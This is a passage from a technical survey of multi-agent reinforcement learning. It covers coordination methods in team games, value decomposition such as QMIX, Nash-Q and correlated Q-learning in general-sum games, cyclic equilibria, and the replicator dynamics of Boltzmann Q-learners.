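| Q-learning | 99.97% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

Lenient learning does well here because partners make most of their mistakes early, while random rewards are equally misleading throughout. However, Wei and Luke note that it often takes longer to converge than greedier methods, and they tested only two-agent games.

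More agents make the noise worse. If each agent explores 10% of the time, at least one is exploring on 19% of steps in a team of two and on 65% in a team of ten. On the surface with 270 actuators, where each actuator also misfired once in a thousand steps, the optimistic learners failed. After 300 trials, plain independent Q-learners moved the object to its goal in about 20 steps, compared with a minimum of three. Albrecht and colleagues describe later work that applied hysteretic and lenient updates to deep networks.

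### A guarantee for every team game

Joint-action learners have enough information to coordinate better. Claus and Boutilier had them choose which actions to explore by mixing each action's expected value with its best possible value. In the penalty game with k = −10, the agents always reached a best joint action, but Claus and Boutilier had no proof that the method would work in other games.

Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm that converges to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team Markov game. They call it optimal adaptive learning. Each agent observes everyone's actions and does the following:

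1. It estimates R and P from its records and computes Q-values for joint actions from these estimates.
2. In each state it builds a "virtual game", in which a joint action pays 1 if its Q-value is within a tolerance of the best one and 0 otherwise.
3. It draws a random sample from the most recent joint actions in that state and chooses a best reply to the sample in the virtual game.
4. If the sample shows the others keeping to their parts of one optimal joint action, and the team has recently played an optimal joint action, the agent repeats its own part of the latest one.
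5. It explores at a rate that falls to zero, but slowly enough that it tries everything infinitely often.

The virtual game for the penalty game gives a reward of 1 for (a, a) and (c, c) and 0 for everything else. This removes the penalty and any reason to play the safe action b, so the agents only have to settle on the same optimum. Random sampling solves that problem. Suppose agent 1 has just played a and agent 2 has played c. If each replied only to the other's last move, they would swap actions and fail to match again, perhaps forever. If they reply to random samples from a longer memory, one agent eventually switches while the other stays.

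The tolerance is there because agents may see different noise in their rewards. One might estimate 10.1 for (a, a) and 9.9 for (c, c), while the other estimates the reverse. If the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the errors in the estimates, the virtual game eventually contains exactly the optimal joint actions.

A simpler solution is a convention, such as always choosing the alphabetically first optimal joint action. Wang and Sandholm object that designers cannot always impose a convention, and that agents with different noise may never see an exact tie to break. Wei and Luke nevertheless consider convergence to an optimum "not particularly interesting" for agents that see everyone's actions. Optimal adaptive learning also needs a value for every joint action, so it does not help with large teams.

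### Splitting the team's Q-value

Value decomposition avoids the joint table by building the team's Q-value, Q_tot, out of one Q-value per agent. Each agent has a network for its own Q_i, whose input is what that agent has observed. The parts have to fit together in such a way that the agents can act separately. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, state the requirement, called the Individual-Global-Max condition:

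argmax_{a₁, …, aₙ} Q_tot = ( argmax_a₁ Q₁, …, argmax_aₙ Qₙ )

If every agent takes its own greedy action, the team must be taking the jointly greedy one. The training target r + γ max Q_tot is then also easy to compute, because each agent can find its own maximum. For the 270 actuators, this means comparing 1,350 Q-values instead of 5²⁷⁰. Training otherwise works as in a deep Q-network, with a replay memory and a target network, and the team reward is the only reward.

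Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues proposed in 2017, use a plain sum:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so the condition holds. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a sum cannot represent tasks in which the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. If the agents in the climbing game try all nine joint actions equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error predicts −9.2 for (a, a), whose reward is 11, and 8.8 for (c, c), whose reward is 5. This sum ranks each agent's actions by their average reward with a random partner, so VDN makes the same mistake as an independent learner.

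QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a mixing network f that also sees the global state s during training:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Raising one agent's Q-value can never lower the team's, so individually greedy actions are also jointly greedy. The network keeps this property by using only non-negative mixing weights. As described in *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), which applies the method to teams of language models, a second network computes the weights from the state, and the method then takes their absolute values.

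A team's Q-value can be something other than the sum of its agents' Q-values and still never fall when one of them rises. Suppose two robots get a reward of 10 if both push a heavy box and 0 otherwise. No sum of their individual Q-values, Q₁ and Q₂, matches the rewards for all four pairs of actions. The minimum of Q₁ and Q₂ does if each robot's Q-value is 10 for pushing and 0 for waiting, and the minimum never falls when either Q-value rises.

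QMIX cannot represent the game of matching letters. If Q₁(A) is at least Q₁(B), then Q_tot must be at least as high for A as for B whatever agent 2 does, but in this game agent 1's better action is whichever letter agent 2 chooses. With equal data on all four joint actions, two kinds of monotonic table fit equally well. One gives 10 for one matching pair and 3.33 for everything else, so the agents coordinate. The other gives 6.67 for both matching pairs and one mismatch, and 0 for the other mismatch, so greedy agents may choose the mismatch valued at 6.67.

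In the climbing game, the restriction favours the wrong joint action. Agent 1's best action again depends on agent 2's, and with equal data on all nine cells, the monotonic table with the smallest squared error has its highest value at (c, c). The best monotonic table that ranks (a, a) first has a squared error almost 50% larger. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the training error as a sum that weights each joint action's error by how often the agents play it. Once they mostly play (c, c), a large error at (a, a) adds little to the total, so more training may not correct it.

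Several successors to QMIX relax the restriction. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) describes QTRAN, which adds constraints that tie the individual values to a more general joint value, and QPLEX, which separates values from advantages as a dueling network does. Both can represent more games than QMIX while keeping individual and joint choices consistent. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) lets the mixing network learn any function. It hypothesizes that nearly greedy exploration will lead the agents to consistent values anyway, so the architecture does not have to enforce consistency.

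### Comparison with policy gradients

The main alternative is MAPPO, the multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change a policy. During training, a critic evaluates the agents' behaviour using information about the whole team. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, as in QMIX.

QMIX became known for its results in small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In 2021 Chao Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO, an on-policy method, often matched or beat QMIX and other off-policy methods in these battles and on other standard tests. Many researchers had expected on-policy methods to need too much data.

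In recent benchmarks, MAPPO does better than QMIX, but not better than value decomposition methods in general. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compared methods on a wide range of fully cooperative tasks. QMIX was mediocre on most of them and failed completely in a simulated warehouse and on many foraging tasks, but it earned the highest rewards on the PettingZoo tasks. QPLEX, another value decomposition method, generally did better than QMIX and was among the four most consistent methods, as was MAPPO. Some of QMIX's weakness therefore probably comes from its particular mixing network.

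Results were more one-sided in *VolleyBots* (2025), a simulator for drones that play volleyball. MAPPO and two related on-policy methods completed all three cooperative tasks, while QMIX and another off-policy method failed. But on-policy methods also did better when a drone flew alone, so the difference may have more to do with controlling drones than with coordinating them.

Policy-gradient methods can also settle on a poor equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues describe a game in which two agents get 1 if both play A and 100 if both play B. The agents lose 100 if agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A, and get 0 if agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B. In one method that Zhao and colleagues consider, agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees its choice. If agent 1 tries B before agent 2 has learned to match it, the loss makes agent 1 less likely to try B again, and the pair may settle on both playing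 A. The convergence theorems for such sequential methods guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, as Claus and Boutilier's theorem did for Q-learners.

Zhao and colleagues train the whole team as a single agent. Their network combines all the observations into one vector that summarises a common plan, and each agent then picks its action given that plan. The number of outputs grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. The method did better than MAPPO-style and sequential methods on StarCraft II, simulated robots and a football game. It suits only teams that can share all their observations while they act, such as a fleet of taxis with one dispatcher. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it always finds the best joint policy, because PPO with a neural network has no such guarantee even for one agent.

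## Why does the approach fail in general-sum games?

The methods for zero-sum and team games converge because a small change in the Q-values causes only a small change in the value of a state. This isn't guaranteed in general-sum games, where a state can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Even when there is only one equilibrium, a tiny change in one agent's Q-values can greatly change another agent's payoff.

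### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended Littman's work on zero-sum games to general-sum games. Their method is now called Nash-Q. For every agent j, the learner updates

Q_j(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α) Q_j(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α [ r_j + γ Nash_j(Q₁(s'), …, Qₙ(s')) ]

where Nash_j is agent j's payoff in the chosen Nash equilibrium of the stage game in s'. An agent cannot look into the others' tables, so it keeps a copy of its own for each of them and updates it from the actions and rewards it observes. With n agents and m actions each, that makes n · mⁿ entries per state.

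The agents must also choose the same equilibrium. When s' is the game of Chicken, a reward of 0 and a γ of 0.9 give agent 1 a target of 1.8, 4.2 or 6.3, depending on the equilibrium. If each agent picks its own best equilibrium, both drive straight and get 0. Hu and Wellman acknowledged in 1998 that their method needs help from other learning techniques when a game has several equilibria.

Their convergence theorem requires the stage games to have one of two special kinds of equilibrium:

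- At a global optimum, every agent gets its highest payoff in the whole stage game.
- At a saddle point, no agent loses anything if the others depart from the equilibrium.

The condition applies to every stage game that arises during learning, including those built from early, inaccurate Q-values. In their 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues wrote that a game is extremely unlikely to meet this condition, and that it is hard to check in advance whether it does.

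Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested the method on two games that break the condition. In both, two agents start in the bottom corners of a 3-by-3 grid and move at the same time. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal, and if both try to enter the same square, they bounce back with a small penalty. In the first game, each agent's goal is the diagonally opposite corner. Several pairs of shortest routes avoid a collision, and all are worth the same, so there is only one set of equilibrium Q-values. Nash-Q converged consistently in this game.

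In the second game, both agents head for the top middle square, and a barrier above each starting corner blocks the way up half the time. An agent that first steps sideways into the bottom middle avoids its barrier, but only one agent can do so. As in Chicken, each wants the other to give way. This game has three sets of equilibrium Q-values, and Nash-Q sometimes failed to converge.

Agents found a jointly optimal pair of routes more often with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning, and both agents did better when at least one used Nash-Q. Good results are therefore possible without the theorem's conditions, but nothing else guarantees such results.

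### The flaw in the first proof

The 1998 proof relied on a lemma stating that the Nash-Q update is a contraction. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap in the lemma's proof, gave a counterexample and proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

A stage game in which only agent 2 has a choice shows the basic difficulty:

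| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's Q-value** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 2's Q-value** | 1 | 1.01 |

Agent 2 chooses Right, so the state is worth 0 to agent 1. If agent 2's Q-value for Left rises by 0.02, agent 2 chooses Left and the state is worth 10 to agent 1. There is only one equilibrium both before and after the change, so a better rule for choosing among equilibria would not help. This jump cannot happen in a team game, where agent 1 has the same Q-values as agent 2, or in a zero-sum game, where agent 1's Q-values are the negatives of agent 2's. In both cases, two actions that are almost equally good for agent 2 are also almost equally good for agent 1.

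Hu and Wellman's two kinds of equilibrium also rule out such jumps. At a global optimum, an agent's payoff is its largest Q-value. At a saddle point, the payoff is the agent's minimax value, because the other agents cannot lower it by changing their policies and the agent cannot raise it by changing only its own. Neither value changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values.

But some games have both kinds. In the stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can hunt hare alone:

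| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, the equilibrium where both hunters hunt stag is a global optimum, worth 10 to each, and the one where both hunt hare is a saddle point, worth 1 to each. A learner that switched between these equilibria would have no single target, so it has to choose the same one throughout.

Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q (2001) made the assumption about the other agent explicit. A designer tells the agent in advance whether the other agent is a friend or a foe, and the agent runs Friend-Q for a friend or minimax-Q for a foe. It needs to see the others' actions but not their rewards, and it keeps only its own table. Both versions always converge. They reach the correct equilibrium values in the games that Hu and Wellman's theorem covers, but in other games the assumption may be false. Shoham and colleagues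 noted that, apart from zero-sum and team games, games covered by the theorem are hard to find in practice.

### Correlated equilibrium

In the early 2000s Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall used correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. Suppose a referee draws the recommended joint action from a probability distribution π and tells each player only its own part. In a correlated equilibrium, for every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b, obeying must be at least as good:

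Σ_a₋ᵢ π(a_i, a₋ᵢ) R_i(a_i, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ_a₋ᵢ π(a_i, a₋ᵢ) R_i(b, a₋ᵢ)

In the earlier Chicken example, a driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The expected payoff is 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 for swerving and 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 for going straight, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by going straight instead of 6 by swerving.

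A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. The constraints that define a correlated equilibrium are linear in the joint distribution π, so a linear program can find the best one for any linear objective. *Multiagent Learning in Games* (Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues, 2005) sets up the program that maximises the total payoff in Chicken. The solution gives the drivers a total of 10.5, compared with 9, 9 and 9.33 in the three Nash equilibria.

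A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to satisfy. The player has to decide whether to obey before hearing its recommendation, and the alternative is to play one fixed action b throughout:

Σ_a π(a) R_i(a) ≥ Σ_a π(a) R_i(b, a₋ᵢ)

Suppose a referee for rock-paper-scissors always tells both players to make the same throw and picks each throw a third of the time. A player who obeys scores 0, and a player who ignores the referee and always makes the same throw also scores 0 on average, so the referee's rule is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to throw rock knows the other will throw rock too, and can win with paper.

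Coarse correlated equilibria matter because simple learners approach them without anyone coordinating their actions. An agent has no external regret if, in the long run, no fixed action would have earned it more on average. If every agent in a repeated game has no external regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Greenwald and colleagues describe a stricter kind of no-regret learning that leads to the set of correlated equilibria. In both cases the frequencies may keep moving within the set.

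A stage game usually has many correlated equilibria, so correlated Q-learning needs a selection rule. Four rules give these results in Chicken:

| Rule | Maximises | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Egalitarian | The lowest payoff | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Plutocratic | The highest payoff | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
| Dictatorial | One chosen agent's payoff | 7, 2 if agent 1 is the dictator |

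If all agents use the same selection rule and break ties in the same way, they agree on an equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues objected that the agents may not have the shared signal that this equilibrium needs. A selection rule also does not remove the jumps in value, because when only one agent has a choice in a stage game, all four rules select the same equilibrium unless that agent's best actions tie.

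### A game that Q-values cannot solve

In 2005 Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that the problem goes deeper than the choice of equilibrium. Their example has two states and two players. Player 1 moves in state 1 and Player 2 moves in state 2. The player whose turn it is can "keep", which leaves the game in the same state, or "send", which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are:

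| | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1, keep** | 1 | 0 |
| **State 1, send** | 0 | 3 |
| **State 2, keep** | 3 | 1 |
| **State 2, send** | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 would like to be in state 2 if Player 2 keeps the game there, while Player 2 would like to send the game back if Player 1 will return it. No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by switching:

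| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who switches | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send | Player 1, to keep | 0 | 4 |
| Keep | Send | Player 2, to keep | 0 | 4 |
| Keep | Keep | Player 1, to send | 4 | 9 |
| Send | Keep | Player 2, to send | 4 | 5.14 |

The values are for the switching player, starting in its own state. After the last switch, both players send again and the sequence repeats. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". Each player here sees the state and moves alone, so the usual reason to randomise, hiding the next move as in rock-paper-scissors, does not apply.

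Every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. In this one, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 sends with probability 5/12. To check this, suppose that state 1 is worth 4 to Player 1 and state 2 is worth 16/3. Then in state 1:

- Keeping is worth 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4.
- Sending is worth 0 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 4.

Player 1 is indifferent, so sending with probability 2/3 is as good as any other choice. The assumed value of state 2, 16/3, is also correct. If Player 2 keeps, Player 1 gets 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7, and if Player 2 sends, Player 1 gets 3/4 × 4 = 3. The weighted average is 7/12 × 7 + 5/12 × 3 = 16/3.

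For Player 2, state 1 is worth 16/3 and state 2 is worth 4. In state 2, keeping is worth 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4 and sending is worth 3/4 × 16/3 = 4, so Player 2 is indifferent too. In state 1, Player 2 gets 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if Player 1 sends and 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 if Player 1 keeps. Player 1 sends with probability 2/3, so state 1 is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 = 16/3 to Player 2.

These are all the equilibrium Q-values:

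| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1, keep** | 4 | 4 |
| **State 1, send** | 4 | 6 |
| **State 2, keep** | 7 | 4 |
| **State 2, send** | 3 | 4 |

Even an agent that has learned this table perfectly cannot work out from it how to play. In state 1, Player 1's two Q-values are both 4, so any probability of sending is a best reply. In matching pennies, a player can find its probabilities from the stage game, because they must leave its opponent indifferent. Player 1 cannot do this in state 1, because Player 2 has no choice to make there. Player 1 needs the probability 2/3 to make Player 2 indifferent in state 2, which is a different stage game.

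The main theorem is that for every NoSDE game there is another with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards, whose equilibrium has exactly the same Q-values but a different policy and different state values.

A small change to the rewards in the game above produces a second game with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium. In the second game, Player 2 receives 1/4 instead of 0 when Player 1 keeps in state 1 and when Player 2 sends in state 2. In equilibrium, Player 1 now sends with probability 1/2, and Player 2 still sends with probability 5/12. State 1 is therefore worth 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 4 = 5 to Player 2. Player 2's Q-value for keeping in state 1 is 1/4 + 3/4 × 5 = 4, the same as before, and so is the Q-value for sending in state 2. The other Q-values are also unchanged. A procedure that uses only the Q-table therefore can't compute both equilibria, because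 Player 1 must send with probability 2/3 in the first game and 1/2 in the second.

The theorem does not rule out other ways of learning an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues pointed out that storing state values as well as Q-values might be enough, though they knew of no algorithm that did this. Storing both would work in the first game, where Player 2's value for state 1 is 4 + 2p when Player 1 sends with probability p, so a stored value of 16/3 gives p = 2/3. An agent that knows the rewards and transitions can also work out the equilibrium directly.

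Nash-Q and correlated Q-learning both choose their policies from Q-values. When only one player can act, both methods choose the action with the highest Q-value for that player. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with such rules, starting from zero, never converges to the equilibrium values of the first game. Value iteration uses the exact rewards and transitions, so noise and poor exploration do not cause the failure.

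Friend-or-Foe Q converges here, but to the wrong policies. If both players treat each other as friends, both learn to send. Player 1 expects a value of 9 in state 1 because it assumes Player 2 will keep the game in state 2, but it gets 0 forever. If they treat each other as foes, both learn to keep, and Player 1 gets 4 when it could get 9 by sending.

### Cycles instead of fixed policies

Value iteration fails in this game because, starting from zero, it settles into a repeating sequence of five pairs of policies. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating such a sequence as the solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players follow a fixed sequence of stationary policies and start again when it ends, and no player can gain by departing from it at any point.

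Value iteration works backwards from the future, so the players have to use the policies in reverse order. For the two-state game this gives:

| Step in the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

Before long, the game is in state 1 only at step 4 of each five-step cycle and in state 2 at the other steps. Player 1 then earns 9 per cycle, or 1.8 per step, and Player 2 earns 6, or 1.2 per step. In the stationary equilibrium they average about 1.21 and 1.13 per step, so the cycle is better for both. Player 2 sends at step 3 because it knows Player 1 will send the game straight back at step 4, which earns Player 2 a reward of 3.

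The players' actions in the cycle depend only on the state and the step, so the cycle is not a system of rewards and punishments. But the players must agree on which step they are at. If Player 2 thought it was step 3 when Player 1 thought it was step 1, Player 2 would send the game to Player 1 when Player 1 was about to keep it.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds a cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game. In other general-sum games, the values stay within bounds, so they must eventually come close to earlier values. If the values differ by at most ε from those k steps earlier, the policies from those k steps form a cycle from which no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. Value iteration therefore always reaches an approximate cyclic equilibrium, but the theory gives no bound on the cycle's length or on how long it takes to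 appear.

To see how common the problem is, they generated random games with rewards from 0 to 99, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.75. In the first set, players took turns in games with two to five states and two to ten actions, with 1,000 games for each combination. Value iteration found a stationary equilibrium in most games. Of the games where it did not, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that it missed. Cycles of at most 100 policies appeared in 99.99% of the games.

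Convergence was harder in games with simultaneous moves. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of eight versions of value iteration, including Friend, Foe and five correlated rules, reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. Failure to converge to a stationary equilibrium became more common as the number of states grew, probably because a larger game has more places where a cycle can start.

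Cycles also appear outside random games. Greenwald and colleagues report that value iteration with the egalitarian rule cycles in Hu and Wellman's first grid game, where Nash-Q had converged consistently.

### What should multi-agent learning achieve?

A cyclic equilibrium rescues the algorithm by changing what counts as a solution. Shoham and colleagues had already argued in 2003 that researchers had never agreed on the problem these algorithms were meant to solve. "If Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" they asked, and they offered four research agendas that would make sense:

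- Descriptive: How do people learn when others around them are learning too?
- Distributed AI: If one designer controls all the agents, what should each of them run so that together they reach a good policy?
- Equilibrium: Which learning algorithms are best replies to each other, so that nobody gains by switching to a different one?
- AI: How should a single agent learn in order to do well against a given class of other agents?

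They placed minimax-Q in the last agenda and learning in team games in the second, but Nash-Q and its successors fitted none of the agendas. An agent has a reason to play a minimax policy because it guarantees a payoff against any opponent, whereas a Nash policy guarantees nothing unless the other agents play their parts of the equilibrium. If an outside authority tells the agents which equilibrium to play, it is unclear why they need to learn to coordinate. An equilibrium of each stage game is also not obviously what matters to agents who meet repeatedly.

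Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, expanded the argument and added a fifth agenda, in which learning is a way to compute properties of a game, such as its equilibria. Nash-Q fits this agenda best. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), a survey, similarly describes most such update rules as ways of computing equilibria rather than as natural behaviour for self-interested agents. But the two-state game is evidence against Nash-Q even as a way of computing equilibria.

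The expanded paper also warned that learning cannot be separated from teaching. In this game, Down is always better for the row player, whatever the column player does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the row player always plays Down, an attentive column player learns to play Left, and the row player gets 2 while the column player gets 1. If the row player always plays Up, the column player learns to play Right, and they get 3 and 2 respectively. An agent that always plays the best reply to what it has seen would miss these higher payoffs.

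Shoham and colleagues also observed that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments never play the equilibrium strategy, which does not exploit opponents' habits. In complex games, players cannot consider every possible strategy, so equilibrium is a poor guide to what they will do or should do.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2007 in a special issue with replies. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) agreed that researchers should state their goals but thought the agendas relied too much on game theory. His example was simulated robot soccer, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and acts ten times a second on incomplete information. One can describe this as a game in principle, but Stone saw little hope of finding any equilibrium with the methods of the time. His own agents had learned skills such as how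 and where to pass without a model of what their opponents would do.

Stone also defended single-agent methods against Shoham and colleagues, who had written that there was no prior reason to expect these methods to work among several learners. Stone replied that there was no prior reason to think they could not, and that they might be useful as a first attempt even when their assumptions fail. He added that teaching works only if the other agent learns; two agents that try to bully each other in Chicken will crash.

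Other replies also asked for a wider view. Mannor and Shamma (2007), in *Multi-agent learning for engineers*, looked for the question in engineering problems, whose assumptions often differ from those of economic game theory. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agreed with much of the criticism but found the field's central concerns narrow given the variety of work in it.

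Equilibrium still has a strong argument in its favour. In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed that a learning algorithm should always settle on a stationary policy, and that this policy should be a best reply whenever the other agents settle too. If every agent's algorithm meets both conditions, the agents can only settle in a Nash equilibrium. Anywhere else, at least one agent could get a higher payoff by changing its policy, and a good learner should eventually do so. Equilibrium is therefore a reasonable test of where learning may stop, though it is little help in deciding how to act before then.

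Shoham and colleagues accepted part of this. They expected two players, especially two computer programs, to approach the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors if they played long enough. They also noted that approximate equilibria had helped programs play poker well. Both games are zero-sum, though, so all equilibria of each game have the same value.

In general-sum games, the test may accept a bad outcome. Two learners that always defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are in equilibrium, and each gets −3 per round. If γ is at least 1/3, it is also an equilibrium for both to play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, and each then gets −1 per round. Bab and Brafman (2008) observed that researchers had concentrated on games with a unique equilibrium value because these gave them a well-defined target to measure algorithms against. Such games are still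 the standard cases. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence for agents that learn only from their own payoffs, but just for the two classes of games in its title. In his 2019 retrospective, Littman wrote that it was "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

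## What do independent Q-learners do over time in repeated games?

Independent Q-learners converge in some classes of repeated games and cycle or behave chaotically in others, and the outcome often depends on how much they explore. They adjust only to the rewards they get, rather than computing an equilibrium at every step as Nash-Q and related algorithms do, so where they end up depends on how they react to each other. In repeated matrix games, differential equations can describe this process closely.

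### From Q-values to policies

Suppose the agents look only at immediate rewards, so each uses the update Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. Write r_a for the average reward of action a against the other agents' current policies, and x_a for the probability that the agent chooses a. If α is small and the agent updates all its actions equally often, its Q-values approximately follow

dQ_a/dt = α(r_a − Q_a)

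With Boltzmann exploration, x_a = e^(Q_a/T) / Σ_b e^(Q_b/T). Differentiating the logarithm of x_a gives

(dx_a/dt) / x_a = (1/T) [ dQ_a/dt − Σ_b x_b dQ_b/dt ]

The Boltzmann rule also implies that Q_a − Q_b = T ln(x_a/x_b). Substituting both facts removes the Q-values and leaves an equation for the policy:

(dx_a/dt) / x_a = (α/T) [ r_a − Σ_b x_b r_b ] + α Σ_b x_b ln(x_b/x_a)

The first term by itself is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which x_a is a type's share of the population and r_a is its reproductive success. Under this term, the agent plays an action more often over time if it earns more than the agent's average.

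The second term pushes the agent towards choosing all actions equally often. Suppose two actions have the same reward, but the agent chooses one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The rare action's probability then grows at a relative rate of 0.9 ln 9 ≈ 1.98 times α, while the common one's shrinks at 0.22 times α. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) shows that this term alone always increases entropy, a measure of randomness. *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) comppares the first term to selection and the second to mutation. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) had derived the same kind of equation for agents whose memories of past rewards fade at a fixed rate.

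The assumption of equal updates is false for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the value of the action the agent has just taken. An action the agent tries 1% of the time gets 1% of the updates. Sato and Crutchfield avoid this problem by assuming that the agents play many rounds between policy changes, so that they know each action's average reward.

Another solution is to change the algorithm. In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), Leslie and Collins divide the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action, capping the result at 1. With α = 0.001, an action that the agent chooses 1% of the time gets a learning rate of 0.1, which makes up for its rare updates. In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls proposed a similar correction called frequency-adjusted Q-learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the link to the replicator equation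 for this adjusted version.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Learning stops in the model when every Q-value equals the true average reward, Q_a = r_a. Each agent's policy then satisfies

x_a = e^(r_a/T) / Σ_b e^(r_b/T)

where the rewards r_a depend on the other agents' policies. A set of policies that meets this condition for all agents at once is a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each agent usually picks its better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. As T approaches zero, QREs approach Nash equilibria.

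A QRE can come close to a mixed Nash equilibrium, even though the Q-values at that equilibrium do not determine how to mix. In the earlier version of matching pennies where two heads pay the matcher 3, both players show heads a third of the time at the Nash equilibrium. At the QRE for T = 0.1, the matcher shows heads 34.6% of the time and the other player 32.3%. Heads is then worth 0.29 to the matcher and tails 0.35, and this small difference produces the matcher's mixture. Leslie and Collins show that agents who act on learned values cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium, but can reach what they call a Nash distribution, which is a QRE.

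### Matching pennies and the stag hunt

In ordinary matching pennies, the only QRE is for both players to toss a fair coin, whatever the temperature. Let u be the logarithm of the matcher's odds of showing heads, ln(x/(1 − x)), and v the same for the other player. Near the equilibrium, the model becomes

du/dt = α(v/T − u)
dv/dt = α(−u/T − v)

The terms with 1/T make the players circle the equilibrium, because the matcher moves towards the side the other player favours, while the other player moves away from the side the matcher favours. The terms −u and −v pull both players towards the equilibrium. One loop takes about 2πT/α rounds and multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by e^(−2πT). After one loop, 0.2% of the distance is left at T = 1, about 53% at T = 0.1, and about 94% at T = 0.01.

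Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that the model always settles at a rest point in such games if both players' temperatures are positive. They suspect that an earlier study mistook slow convergence for a permanent cycle. Without the entropy term, the players' strategies in matching pennies would cycle forever.

Their stag hunt has these payoffs:

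| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 6, 6 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability x, stag is worth 6x and hare 2 + x. When both agents have the same temperature, the rest points therefore satisfy

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (5x − 2)/T

Solving this equation gives the following probabilities of hunting stag:

| Temperature | Stable rest points | Unstable rest point |
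|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% and 99.7% | 33% |
| 1 | 94% | None |
| 10 | 51% | None |

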